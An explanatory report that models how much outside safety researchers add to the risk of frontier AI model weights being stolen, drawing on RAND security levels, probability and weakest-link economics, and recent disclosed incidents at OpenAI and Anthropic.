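# How Much Theft Risk Outside Researchers Add When a Frontier AI Lab Is Already Vulnerable

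## The dispute and the terms it uses

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models, sometimes let outsiders study a model before its release. Most of these outsiders are safety researchers, who test whether the model can do dangerous things or behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Someone trying to steal the model could target any of them. Researchers, companies and security specialists disagree about how much that matters, partly because the companies' own defences probably could not keep out a determined foreign intelligence service even if no outsider had access.

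In a hypothetical case, a lab has trained a model but not released it, and 20 safety researchers at universities and small non-profits ask to use it from their own offices for their own experiments. The lab's safety staff would like to say yes. Its security team objects that each researcher would be another person a spy could bribe or trick, and would use another laptop that the lab neither owns nor monitors.

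In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) accept that refusing all access before release keeps the security risk lowest, but then nobody outside the lab can detect a dangerous capability until the model is on the market. They think outside evaluators are unlikely to leak, and expect that known safeguards can probably deal with the risk. *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives another reason to allow access. It argues that safety researchers need the best models as tools for their work, and that public models will probably lag three to six months behind.

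The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The paper describes a standoff in which developers hold back access because they fear the security risk, and evaluators cannot do their job properly. There are also reasons other than fear of theft for holding back access. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted American systems secure before partners received the models.

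### What a thief would take

The security team worries most about the model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities. In a frontier model they fill terabytes of storage. Much of the vocabulary used here comes from RAND (2024), a report on securing model weights by the US non-profit research organisation of that name. It singled out the weights because they are the end product of everything expensive in training, namely computing power, data and research. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that spending but still needs computing power and the model's architecture to run the stolen model. RAND put the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) at the time, and the weights themselves may reveal the architecture.

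Nobody can undo the theft of model weights. A company can change a stolen password so that the old one stops working, but a stolen weight file keeps working on the thief's machines, where the owner cannot monitor its use or enforce usage rules, and the thief can copy it again. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Once a model's weights have been stolen, better security at the lab therefore does nothing to protect that model.

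*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, covers another target for theft besides weights, the techniques and know-how behind models, which can leave a company in a conversation or in somebody's memory. According to the report, a stolen weight file gives the thief a working model at once, while a stolen technique helps only a thief who has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. An outside researcher might leak a technique without having access to the weights, so the two risks need separate estimates.

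In security, exfiltration means the unauthorised removal of weights or other secrets. An access holder is anyone, employee or outsider, with permission to use the model or the systems around it. A channel is the technical route they use to reach the model: a query interface, a remote research server or, at the extreme, a copy of the weights. The number of access holders and the number of channels need not rise together. All 20 researchers in the example could share one query interface that the lab already runs for its customers, or the lab could build a special server for just two of them. Channels also differ enormously in what a thief could steal through them.

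The baseline risk is the chance of theft in a given period, say a year, before the 20 get access. The added risk is the rise in that chance once they have it, in percentage points. To use invented figures, if the chance is 30% without them and 31% with them, the added risk is one percentage point. Much of the public argument conflates the two. "This lab is highly vulnerable" describes the baseline and implies nothing about the added risk without further premises.

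### The two arguments

People who would let the 20 in can reason as follows.

1. A capable state that wants the weights badly enough can get them without any outside researcher, for example through software flaws, suppliers or the lab's own employees.
2. A thief needs only one route that works, and will look for the easiest.
3. The 20 researchers would rarely be an easier route than the ones the state already has.
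4. Therefore the 20 add little to the chance that the state steals the weights.

This chain is pieced together from claims that different people hold. The first premise has the best support. RAND judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not yet defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Some of the specialists it consulted said that no system could ever seriously hinder the best-resourced state operations, while others thought that fairly moderate measures would be enough against anyone.

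The third premise is much weaker. The closest published claim is in a reply under *Model access for third-parties*, whose writer thinks a lab can give outsiders fairly deep access without much increase in risk if they are far fewer than the employees who have it, for instance a fifth as many. By that standard, a lab where 100 employees have access could give access to all 20 outsiders. But the reply's argument is based on the ratio of outsiders to employees and doesn't mention states. It also assumes that an outsider is about as hard to exploit as an employee, which is doubtful if the outsider works on a university laptop.

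A state that can steal from the lab also won't necessarily do it. It may not have tried this year, may try and fail, or may prefer a different lab. If the baseline risk is well short of certainty, the 20 could still add to it, and the conclusion then depends entirely on the third premise.

The security team's case runs differently.

1. To stop the most capable attackers, a lab has to close or watch every route to the weights, because one open route is enough.
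2. Each access holder is a possible route, and so is each channel that the person uses.
3. A lab can vet and watch a few people and a few channels closely, but cannot do the same for many.
4. Therefore, in a lab secure enough to stop such attackers, each of the 20 adds a risk worth counting.

Among the 32 people RAND interviewed, some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the lab drastically cuts the number of people who may access them, for example to the low tens. Others said this was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified, and RAND notes particular disagreement on the matter. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly argue that an algorithmic insight is more likely to leak when more employees or contractors work with it. In the LessWrong thread, a commenter suggests that research groups might reasonably refuse to say whether they have special access, because admitting it would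 attract hackers and spies seeking their API keys (the credentials that let a program query the model). Another participant thought this was too weak a reason for an evaluator to keep quiet about its access.

However, the experts who wanted numbers in the low tens were talking about access to the weights. If 25 people at the lab have that access, giving it to 20 more would nearly double the group. A researcher who uses a query interface receives the model's answers but not the weights file. RAND adds that more constrained interfaces can considerably ease the conflict between security and headcount. The second argument applies to all 20 researchers, whatever their channel, only if someone with just a query interface could still help a thief reach the weights. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the experts' remark about headcount.

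### RAND's scales of attackers and defences

Both sides refer to "capable" attackers and "secure" labs, but these terms are too vague to settle the dispute. RAND's report has a scale for each. Operational capacity (OC) ranks attacks by the people, time, money and prior access behind them. Security level (SL) ranks systems by the strongest attack they can probably stop. Both scales run from one to five, so an SL3 system can probably stop attacks up to OC3.

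| Level | The attack (OC) | The defence (SL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs: one person with limited training, several days, up to $1,000 | Likely stops amateurs |
| 2 | Professional opportunists: one capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Likely stops most untargeted or moderate-effort professional attacks |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders: ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and skill but real access | Likely stops crime syndicates and insiders |
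| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies: 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state powers such as intercepting communications | Likely stops most of these operations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states: 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Could plausibly claim to stop most of these operations |

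RAND's wording is weaker for the highest level, SL5. It writes only that somebody could plausibly claim an SL5 system will stop an OC5 operation, not that the system will "likely" do so. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach for the time being.

The OC scale also ranks operations, and one country can mount operations of very different sizes. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while only a handful of projects receive OC5-level effort. The claim that "a capable state can get in anyway" is therefore incomplete without an estimate of how much the state is willing to spend on this particular lab.

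RAND's SL2 measures do not address insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 is the first level designed to stop them, partly by reducing the number of people with access to the weights and partly by making it hard to copy the weights through the remaining interfaces. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that the two leading labs are at or just below SL3.

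The insiders RAND places in OC3 are people such as a disgruntled senior researcher, who has good access but few resources. A researcher recruited by a foreign intelligence service is harder to defend against. RAND's descriptions of OC4 and OC5 include specialists in recruiting and running human sources, so an operation of that size can work through someone with access and supply its own technical staff. A lab that meets SL3 should be able to withstand one disgruntled employee or visitor, but SL3 doesn't assure protection against a visitor backed by a state agency.

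### How both claims can be true

If the 20 researchers work with a lab at SL2 or SL3 and a state has made stealing the lab's weights a top priority, the state already has several good routes. In most cases where it could succeed through one of the researchers, it would also have succeeded through an unpatched server or a bribed employee, so the added route seldom changes the outcome. The first argument therefore applies fairly well to this lab, provided that the researchers' channel is not much easier to attack than the other routes.

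The second argument is right if the same 20 people work in a lab that has reached SL5. The weights there sit on an isolated network, few people can get near them, and the state's ordinary routes mostly fail. A new person with a new connection to that network may be the state's best opening in years. This would be true of three researchers as well as 20. Both sides can therefore be right, if the side that calls the added risk trivial is thinking of today's labs and the side that calls it serious is thinking of the kind of lab that today's companies may need to become.

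The added risk depends on the attacker as much as on the lab. An SL3 lab that is vulnerable to an OC5 operation is still, by definition, mostly secure against criminals. A criminal group that has failed to get in by other means could gain a foothold through a visiting researcher's badly protected laptop, and a state's ability to break in elsewhere doesn't help that group. Outside researchers can therefore add real risk from other attackers even when a lab's baseline risk from states is high. The first argument leaves those attackers out because its opening premise is only about states.

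When both sides mean the same lab and the same attacker, they disagree about facts: how likely the theft already was, how often the 20 outside researchers would give the attacker a way in that it didn't already have, and how far the lab can restrict their access before it stops being useful for research.

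## How one more access holder changes the chance of theft

Two simple models show how much the 20 outside researchers could add to the chance of theft. In Model 1, each route has an independent chance of working. In Model 2, the attacker compares the routes and takes the cheapest. The inputs are illustrative and show the direction and rough size of the change in risk, but none is an estimate for a real lab.

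### Model 1: independent routes

Let B be the baseline risk for a year, k the number of new people, and q the chance that any one of them gives a thief a working route to the weights in that year. Independence means that knowing whether one route worked would not change the probability that the others did.

1. Without the newcomers, the lab gets through the year with no theft with probability 1 − B.
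2. One new person fails to become a route with probability 1 − q, and all k of them fail with probability (1 − q)^k.
3. The weights stay safe only if the old routes and the new ones all fail, which has probability (1 − B)(1 − q)^k.
4. Subtracting this from 1 − B gives the added risk: (1 − B)(1 − (1 − q)^k).

If k = 20 and q = 0.2%, or one chance in 500 per person per year, the chance that at least one of the 20 is a working route is 3.9%. Adding up the 20 chances gives 4%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts the rare years in which more than one would have worked. Multiplying by 1 − B then lowers the 3.9%.

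| Baseline risk | Risk with the 20 | Added risk | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.4% | 0.4 points | 0.4% |
| 50% | 52.0% | 2.0 points | 4% |
| 5% | 8.7% | 3.7 points | 75% |

A higher baseline reduces the added risk because a researcher who would have let a thief in changes the outcome only in years when the thief would otherwise have failed. At a baseline theft risk of 90% a year, that is one year in ten. This is the "they could break in anyway" argument expressed in numbers, and it is correct within the model.

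The last two columns can make the risk from the same 20 people look very different. The percentage-point increase matters to someone weighing the harm of a theft against the value of the research, because a stolen model does the same damage whichever lab it came from. The relative increase is more useful to a security team that has spent years getting the risk down to 5% and wants to know how much of that work the newcomers would undo.

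The high baseline also limits how much a lab can reduce its risk by refusing access. *Amdahl's Reliability Law* (2015) expresses the weakest-link maxim with a formula that computer designers use for speed, in which the unimproved parts of a system limit the gain from improving one part, however large the improvement. If a lab already has a 90% chance of theft, turning away all 20 researchers leaves that chance at 90%.

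But q matters about as much as B. If each researcher has a 2% chance of becoming a route for theft instead of 0.2%, the 20 researchers add 3.3 percentage points at a baseline of 90%. That is nearly as much as they add at a baseline of 5% when each has a 0.2% chance. Concluding from a high baseline that the added risk is small therefore also requires an assumption about q.

Reliability engineers do the same multiplication for systems that work only if every part works. In an example from ReliaWiki's *RBDs and Analytical System Reliability*, parts with reliabilities of 99.5%, 98.7% and 97.3% make a system with a reliability of 95.55%, lower than that of any single part. Research on ransomware, where criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, also uses the formula. *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) models 50 gangs that each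 attack 100 of 5,000 organisations in a year. If the gangs choose independently, a given organisation has a 63.6% chance that at least one of them attacks it.

### Model 2: the attacker takes the cheapest route

Model 1 treats theft as a random event, but a thief can choose a route. Suppose the attacker knows how much money, time and risk of exposure each route involves, and takes the easiest one by those measures. A new access holder then raises the chance of theft only if they are easier to exploit than the best route the attacker already had.

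If each person's price is drawn at random from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, the expected lowest price among n people is 1/(n + 1). This is because the n prices divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, and the lowest price marks the end of the first gap.

| People with access | Expected cheapest price | Fall | Chance that a newcomer is the cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
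| 1,000, then 1,020 | 0.00100, then 0.00098 | 2% | 2% |
| 10, then 30 | 0.091, then 0.032 | 65% | 67% |

An attacker would ignore the new access holders 98% of the time at the large lab, but the best target at the small lab is probably one of them.

However, a small headcount makes newcomers matter only if the lab has also closed the cheap routes that don't involve people. Suppose the small team also runs a server with a flaw that costs the attacker 0.001 to exploit. The chance that any of the 20 researchers would cost less to exploit is only 2%, however few colleagues they have. If the lab fixes the server and the next-best route costs 0.1, the chance rises to 88%.

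The 65% is a fall in the attacker's price, not a rise in the chance of theft. It matters only to an attacker who could not afford the old price but can afford the new one. Suppose an attacker has a fixed budget of 0.002 and steals the weights if anyone's price is below that. The chance that none of n people has a price that low is (1 − 0.002)^n. This is the same formula as in Model 1, with the budget in place of q, so the two models agree under these assumptions. With 1,000 people, the baseline chance of theft is 86%, and the 20 additional people add 0.5 percentage points. With ten people, the baseline is 2%, and the 20 add 3.8 points.

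### What economists have proved about weakest links

In economics, "weakest link" refers to a specific kind of public good, which is something that benefits a whole group no matter who pays for it. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985) gives the rule as X = min xᵢ, meaning the group gets only as much of the good as its smallest contributor provides. Under the opposite rule, best-shot, only the largest contribution counts.

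Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these rules to computer systems, using city walls as an analogy. A single wall is a weakest-link defence if attackers will come over its lowest point, while several walls are a best-shot defence if only the highest matters. A lab can have both kinds of defence at once. Each researcher's account is a low point in the outer wall, but an attacker who takes over the account may face another wall around the weights. Any value of q, or any price in Model 2, has to account for the difficulty of getting past that second wall.

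Hirshleifer's theory is about people's willingness to contribute, and its conclusions about weakest links are fairly optimistic, because nobody can rely on somebody else's effort when the smallest contribution decides the outcome. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this on volunteers, who shirked least under the weakest-link rule and most under best-shot. But nobody has a reason to do more than the least willing member, so everyone settles at the same level, which may be low. That matching doesn't carry over well to a lab, whose security staff won't stop patching servers because a visiting researcher has an old laptop. The visitor adds one weak point while the other defenses stay in place, so the added risk depends a lot on whether an attacker finds it.

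Varian addresses headcount more directly, proving that a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more people join if they differ in how hard they find it to take care. A larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it very hard, and that person sets the level of care for everybody. If the people are all identical, adding more makes no difference.

In Model 2, too, the last 20 people don't lower the price if all 1,020 cost exactly the same to exploit. In Model 1, 20 identical people do add risk, because each one gives the attacker another independent chance. Which model is more accurate depends on the kind of attack. A bribe that one researcher refuses might well work on a similar colleague, but a software exploit that fails against one up-to-date laptop will probably fail against 19 identical ones.

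An outside researcher also has less to lose from a theft than the lab does, and in Varian's model the person with the least to gain per unit of effort determines how reliable the whole system is. Varian finds that making people liable for any failure isn't enough to fix this. A court should instead set a standard of due care and hold liable only those who fall below it. The equivalent for a lab would be to require outside researchers to meet a minimum standard before they get access, such as working only on laptops the lab manages.

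Hastings and Sethumadhavan's simulation gives this idea some recent support. Organisations ended up better off when all of them had to spend at least 2% of their resources on security in each round than when each chose the spending that was best for itself. Hastings and Sethumadhavan take this as evidence that security is a weakest-link game. The result supports minimum standards for researchers only by analogy, because the simulated organisations are separate companies, each protecting its own money from ransomware gangs, whereas a lab's access holders all protect the same file.

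Due care may not be enough against a state. In Varian's two-player model, the attacker and defender each have a cost of effort and a prize. If the defender's cost is lower relative to its prize than the attacker's, the defender does just enough to make the attacker give up. If the attacker's is lower, the defender has to make as much effort as it can, and the attacker keeps trying anyway. A state that badly wants the weights could easily put a lab in the second position.

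*The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models a defender who repeatedly chooses which of 25 threats to guard against without knowing exactly how much each attack would cost the attacker. The attacker knows these costs and in each round uses the cheapest attack still open, if it is profitable. A defender who is unsure where the weak points are can sensibly leave some of them open, wait for an attack, and then fix what the attacker found. With moderate uncertainty, the best plan is to start with nine defences, compared with 12 for a defender who can invest only once. Attacks then succeed in 6.1% of rounds instead of 2.4%, but the return on security spending rises from 31% to 53%.

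A lab can't copy this plan for its weights. Each successful attack in the model costs the defender $25,000 out of an asset worth $1 million, so most of the asset is still there to protect afterward. If a lab waited for a successful theft to reveal its weakest link, it would already have lost the weights. It can still learn from failed attempts and from thefts elsewhere.

When British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops declined and thieves moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card. Attackers targeting a lab would presumably switch methods too. Twenty outside researchers who add no risk today, because an unpatched server is easier to exploit, may become the easiest route once the lab patches it. A lab that lets them in because its security is already poor should therefore reconsider that decision whenever its security improves.

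### Routes that fail together

Model 1 multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the routes are independent. At a real lab, many of them depend on the same few things.

Suppose the 20 researchers share one login system, and an attacker can exploit their access only through a flaw in that system, which has a 0.2% chance of happening this year. Because the flaw would expose all 20 accounts at once, the researchers together add only as much risk as one of them would. If the baseline chance of theft is 50%, they add 0.1 percentage points, compared with 2.0 if their risks were independent. If employees already use the same login system, the baseline includes the risk from its flaws, and the researchers add nothing through this route.

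Sharing can also raise the risk. Suppose the lab builds a new server for the outsiders, and there is a 3% chance in the year that a thief reaches the weights through the server, regardless of who is using it. With q still at 0.2% and the baseline at 5%, the first researcher to get an account adds 3.0 points, and the other 19 together add another 3.4. Cutting the list from 20 names to ten would reduce the total added risk only from 6.5 points to 4.7. In this case, the decision to build the server matters more than most later decisions about who can use it.

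The attacker's decision to attack is also a shared cause. If a 50% baseline means that a state tries every year and succeeds half the time, the formula applies and the 20 researchers add 2.0 percentage points. If it means that the state tries in half of all years and always succeeds, the researchers add nothing, because the state would have got the weights anyway in the years it tries, and nobody is there to exploit the researchers in the other years. However, Böhme and Moore's attacker acts only when an attack is worth the cost, so a cheaper route through a researcher could prompt an attack in a year that would otherwise have had none.

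Nuclear security specialists have had a similar argument about guards. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards at American nuclear sites, the obvious response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, could make the sites less safe. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) lists Sagan's three reasons: common-mode error, in which one failure disables the whole force; social shirking, in which each guard relies on the others; and overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation supported two of the three, including common-mode error.

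Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agrees that guards aren't independent components but shows how much the conclusion depends on made-up numbers. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. If each new guard instead cuts the others' effectiveness by 15% of its previous value, the force no longer becomes useless. With a cut of 5%, it becomes almost perfectly effective as it grows. Bunn found no public data on the size of the effect, and the same warning applies to every value of q here.

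Bunn also points out that a larger guard force makes a two-person rule possible, under which nobody handles anything critical alone. That benefit mostly doesn't extend to outside researchers, who aren't guarding anything. But Bunn's worry about haste applies to them too. Facilities that hire in a hurry tend to check backgrounds less carefully, and a lab that has to vet 20 people in the week before a release may do the same, which would raise q for all of them. If security staff must also watch the newcomers and have less time for everybody else, the baseline rises too. Model 1 leaves this out because it holds B fixed.

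People responsible for security also commit many insider thefts. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. At a lab, the administrator who issues the 20 accounts could compromise all of them.

### Attackers who cannot see the weakest route

Model 2 needs an attacker who can rank 1,020 people by price. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley thinks security specialists assume far too often that attackers have this sort of knowledge. They usually assume that an attacker will try everything until something works, so the defender must block every attack. Taken literally, this makes almost every individual measure worthless, since blocking all attacks but one is no better than blocking none. It also fails to explain why most of the two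 billion people then online ignored most security advice and were not regularly harmed.

Herley's explanation is that criminals can't tell who is vulnerable, and finding out costs money. If one person in 10,000 is a profitable victim and a criminal needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, the criminal must find a visible trait about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else, and such traits are rare. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) also argues that when criminals attack people in bulk, the defence depends on the combined effort of all the users rather than on the weakest link, because the attack has to make a profit on average.

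*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that singling out victims is worthwhile when their value is easy to see and concentrated in a few of them. A frontier lab fits that description far better than an ordinary user among two billion. Herley also accepts that assuming a persistent attacker is reasonable in high-security settings. The objection therefore doesn't show that the lab as a whole is safe from targeted attack. It still has some force when applied to individual people inside the lab, because a spy who knows which company to rob may not know which of its people would give in.

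Suppose each of 1,000 employees would give in to an approach 1% of the time and each of 20 outside researchers 5% of the time, and that a spy can approach only one person before the lab notices. A spy who picks at random succeeds 1.08% of the time, compared with 1% without the outsiders. A spy who knows who the outsiders are can approach one of them and succeed 5% of the time. In this example, research groups that keep quiet about their special access hold the spy's chance at 1.08% instead of 5%, though a spy service with a year to work on it could probably find out the names.

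Most attackers presumably know something but not everything. For such intermediate cases, Hirshleifer's formula ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives more weight to the smaller ones. Equal weights give an ordinary sum, and putting all the weight on the smallest gives the pure weakest link. In a lab whose attackers are partly informed, the few most exposed people matter most, but the others still matter.

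### People who differ widely

Both models so far treat the 20 researchers as interchangeable, with the same q or with prices from the same range. Suppose instead that 19 of them work on well-managed machines and have a q of 0.05%, while the last shares an unprotected laptop with a housemate and has a q of 3.05%. The average is still 0.2%, and at a baseline of 5% the group adds 3.8 points, almost the same as before. But the person with the laptop now accounts for about three-quarters of that, and the other 19 alone would add 0.9 points. Giving this researcher a better laptop would reduce the risk far more than turning away ten of the others.

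The effect is starker in Model 2. Take the earlier example of a lab whose cheapest existing route costs the attacker 0.001. If outsiders are easier targets than employees, with prices spread between 0 and 0.5, the chance that at least one of the 20 is cheaper than that route is 3.9%, about double the earlier figure. If the lab's access conditions ensure that no researcher costs less than 0.2, the chance is zero, even with 200 researchers. But if the lab then secures everything else so well that the cheapest remaining route costs 0.3, the 0.2 standard is too low, because a researcher who only just meets it is cheaper to exploit than any other route.

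## What a capable state can already do without outside researchers

The case for letting the 20 researchers in assumes that a capable state could steal the weights without them. The most direct recent evidence is a Financial Times story of 4 December 2026 about security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. As Faisal relates, two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3, and that SL3 is well below what it takes to stop a state like China.

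Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint about precision, but an outside assessor can miss weaknesses as well as undisclosed defences, so the true level of security could be lower or higher. Reuters could not independently verify the story, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment. Anthropic's own published position on state attackers, though, is close to the reviewers'.

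### What Anthropic does not try to stop

Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks from its models has an appendix on weight security, which the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises from a security specialist's point of view. Anthropic aims its protections at cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It puts sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with state attackers who can chain together zero-days, which are software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about. It says no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop those state attackers.

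In the February 2026 edition, Anthropic defined the exclusions more precisely. They cover state programmes that specifically target the company, around ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access to them.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, but a company can meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3. RAND expects an SL3 system to stop insiders with real access, many of whom Anthropic excludes from the threats its standard covers. Until May 2025, the standard explicitly left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the change log of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities (Anthropic, 2026). Since then it has left out all sophisticated insiders and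 all state-compromised ones. The standard therefore doesn't commit Anthropic to stopping an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service, or presumably a recruited outside researcher.

The weights still have considerable protection. Anthropic lists ten controls, and a thief would have to defeat several of them together. Limits on outgoing data make copying a file of several terabytes slower and easier to notice. A second employee has to approve each request for access to the weights. Only approved devices that Anthropic manages can log in to the systems that hold the weights, so none of the 20 researchers could log in from a university laptop unless the lab made an exception. Sensitive operations fail if requested from an unapproved network location, even with a valid stolen credential. The August edition also lists ten controls but redacts the caveats on six of them, so outsiders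 can't judge how well they work.

*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen wants the labs to isolate their systems from external networks, tighten control over suppliers and restrict employees' access to sensitive information, all of which could slow down their work on new models. Restricting employees' access applies the security team's argument about headcount to the lab's own staff. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the labs could do a lot more and that somebody should require them to. Without such a requirement, a lab racing its competitors will probably stay near SL3 for some time.

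### A break-in that needed no insider

In 2026, three security researchers reached an internal OpenAI code repository without help from anyone inside the company. Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini work at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, and they used Claude Opus 5, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. According to The Hacker News (2026), they combined a flaw in Discourse, the open-source software that runs OpenAI's public help forum, with a flaw in OpenAI's own login system. This let them take over several OpenAI employees' accounts on ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent, and from there they reached the repository. They submitted a harmless change to prove they could, then stopped and reported the flaws.

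They got that far less than 72 hours after their first look. Kanchwala (2026), in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems*, puts their AI spending at under $3,000. According to Hacktron, OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the report and later paid a $6,500 bounty. This was a small operation on RAND's scale, involving more people than an OC2 attack but much less time and less money.

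The team reached code but not weights. A code repository at a frontier lab could well contain algorithmic insights, so the break-in is better evidence that a state could steal techniques than that it could steal a model. Because the team stopped when it did, the public record doesn't show whether a thief could have gone from those accounts to the weights, but it does show that an attacker with far fewer resources than a state could get past a leading lab's outer defences. If the 20 researchers had held accounts on the same login system, the flaw might have exposed those accounts too, but an attacker who already controlled employees' accounts would have had little use for them.

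In May 2026, attackers reached two OpenAI employees' devices by compromising TanStack, a family of open-source website-building tools that OpenAI staff relied on, according to The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices* (2026).

AI is also making attacks cheaper. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes attackers who work faster and on more targets with fewer resources. CyberScoop reports that in one case, attackers used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, an AI workflow examining the built-in software of network equipment found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. RAND set its budgets for each class of attacker in 2024, so they probably overstate what an attack of a given strength costs now. Cheaper attacks raise the baseline risk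 from criminals as well as states.

### The routes RAND counted

RAND identified 38 attack vectors, each a specific method of getting closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- getting at data or networks in less direct ways, such as wiretaps
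- unauthorised physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion

Only the last category involves recruiting or coercing people, so a state that never approached a researcher would still have many other routes to try. But counting categories understates the role of people, because attackers often get credentials by tricking whoever holds them, and a supplier's employee can take a bribe as easily as the lab's own. The list also doesn't show which routes would work at a particular lab.

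RAND scored how feasible each vector would be for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5, assuming a victim at about SL1. A high score for an OC5 operation therefore means that the operation could probably use the vector against a weakly defended organisation. OpenAI and Anthropic are better defended than that, even if the reviews are right.

Comparing OC5's scores for human and technical routes supports only limited conclusions. If bribery and zero-days both score highly, the best state services can use either against a weak victim, and an extra person to bribe hardly matters. But the scores wouldn't show which costs less against a lab at SL3, and the claim that outsiders add little depends on that comparison. Better security also doesn't make every route harder by the same amount, since patching a server doesn't stop a person who already has permission to log in.

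### People outside the lab who already have access

Anthropic already runs its models in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights would be on other companies' machines even without the 20 researchers. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that this broke Anthropic's promise to protect its weights against corporate espionage teams. Habryka reasoned that if a senior executive at one of the three cloud companies ordered such a team to take the weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and that it is extremely hard to protect a machine's memory from someone with physical access to it.

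Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company's ASL-3 protections apply in every cloud environment. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the scenario was out of scope because the May 2025 change excluded sophisticated insiders, which he said can include people at partner companies. Habryka thought almost nobody would read "insider" that way. Karnofsky also doubted that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI is far more capable.

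Habryka and Karnofsky's disagreement about the word is also about the size of the baseline group. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition covers 2,000 to 3,000 people, while most readers would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky rejected the larger figure, saying that thousands of people at partner companies do not have authorised access to the weights. Habryka replied that authorisation does not matter, because a thief needs only physical or digital access to the machines.

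Adding 20 people would enlarge the group by about 1% if the larger figure is right, and by 20% to 40% if the smaller one is. Both percentages assume that the 20 get access comparable to the existing members', which a researcher with a query interface would not have. If the cloud companies' staff are already the easiest route, an attacker would probably still target them before a few outsiders with less access.

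Contractors are a much larger group, though their access is shallower. Anthropic uses outside vendors whose workers give feedback on its models' answers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, roughly 50,000 of these workers, vetted only by the vendors, had about 133 million exchanges with the models between May 2025 and April 2026 while the filters that block biological-weapons content were off. Giving twenty researchers the same kind of access would hardly change the number of people who have it.

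However, the same vendor platforms also give reason not to treat outsiders as harmless. In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors with narrow permissions had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable, but got no weights or customer data. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Mythos Preview was reachable for about two weeks and that Anthropic did not know of the problem until it received an outside tip. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

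### No confirmed theft

All of this is evidence about what attackers can do, but the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment prepared for governments, states that no confirmed theft of model weights was known as of December 2025. The incidents disclosed since then don't clearly change that. Hacktron stopped at the code repository, and the contractors could only query the models. Anthropic has also accused seven labs based in China, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of distillation attacks since February 2026, according to CyberScoop. Distillation means training another model on the original model's answers, which copies some of the original's abilities without taking its weights.

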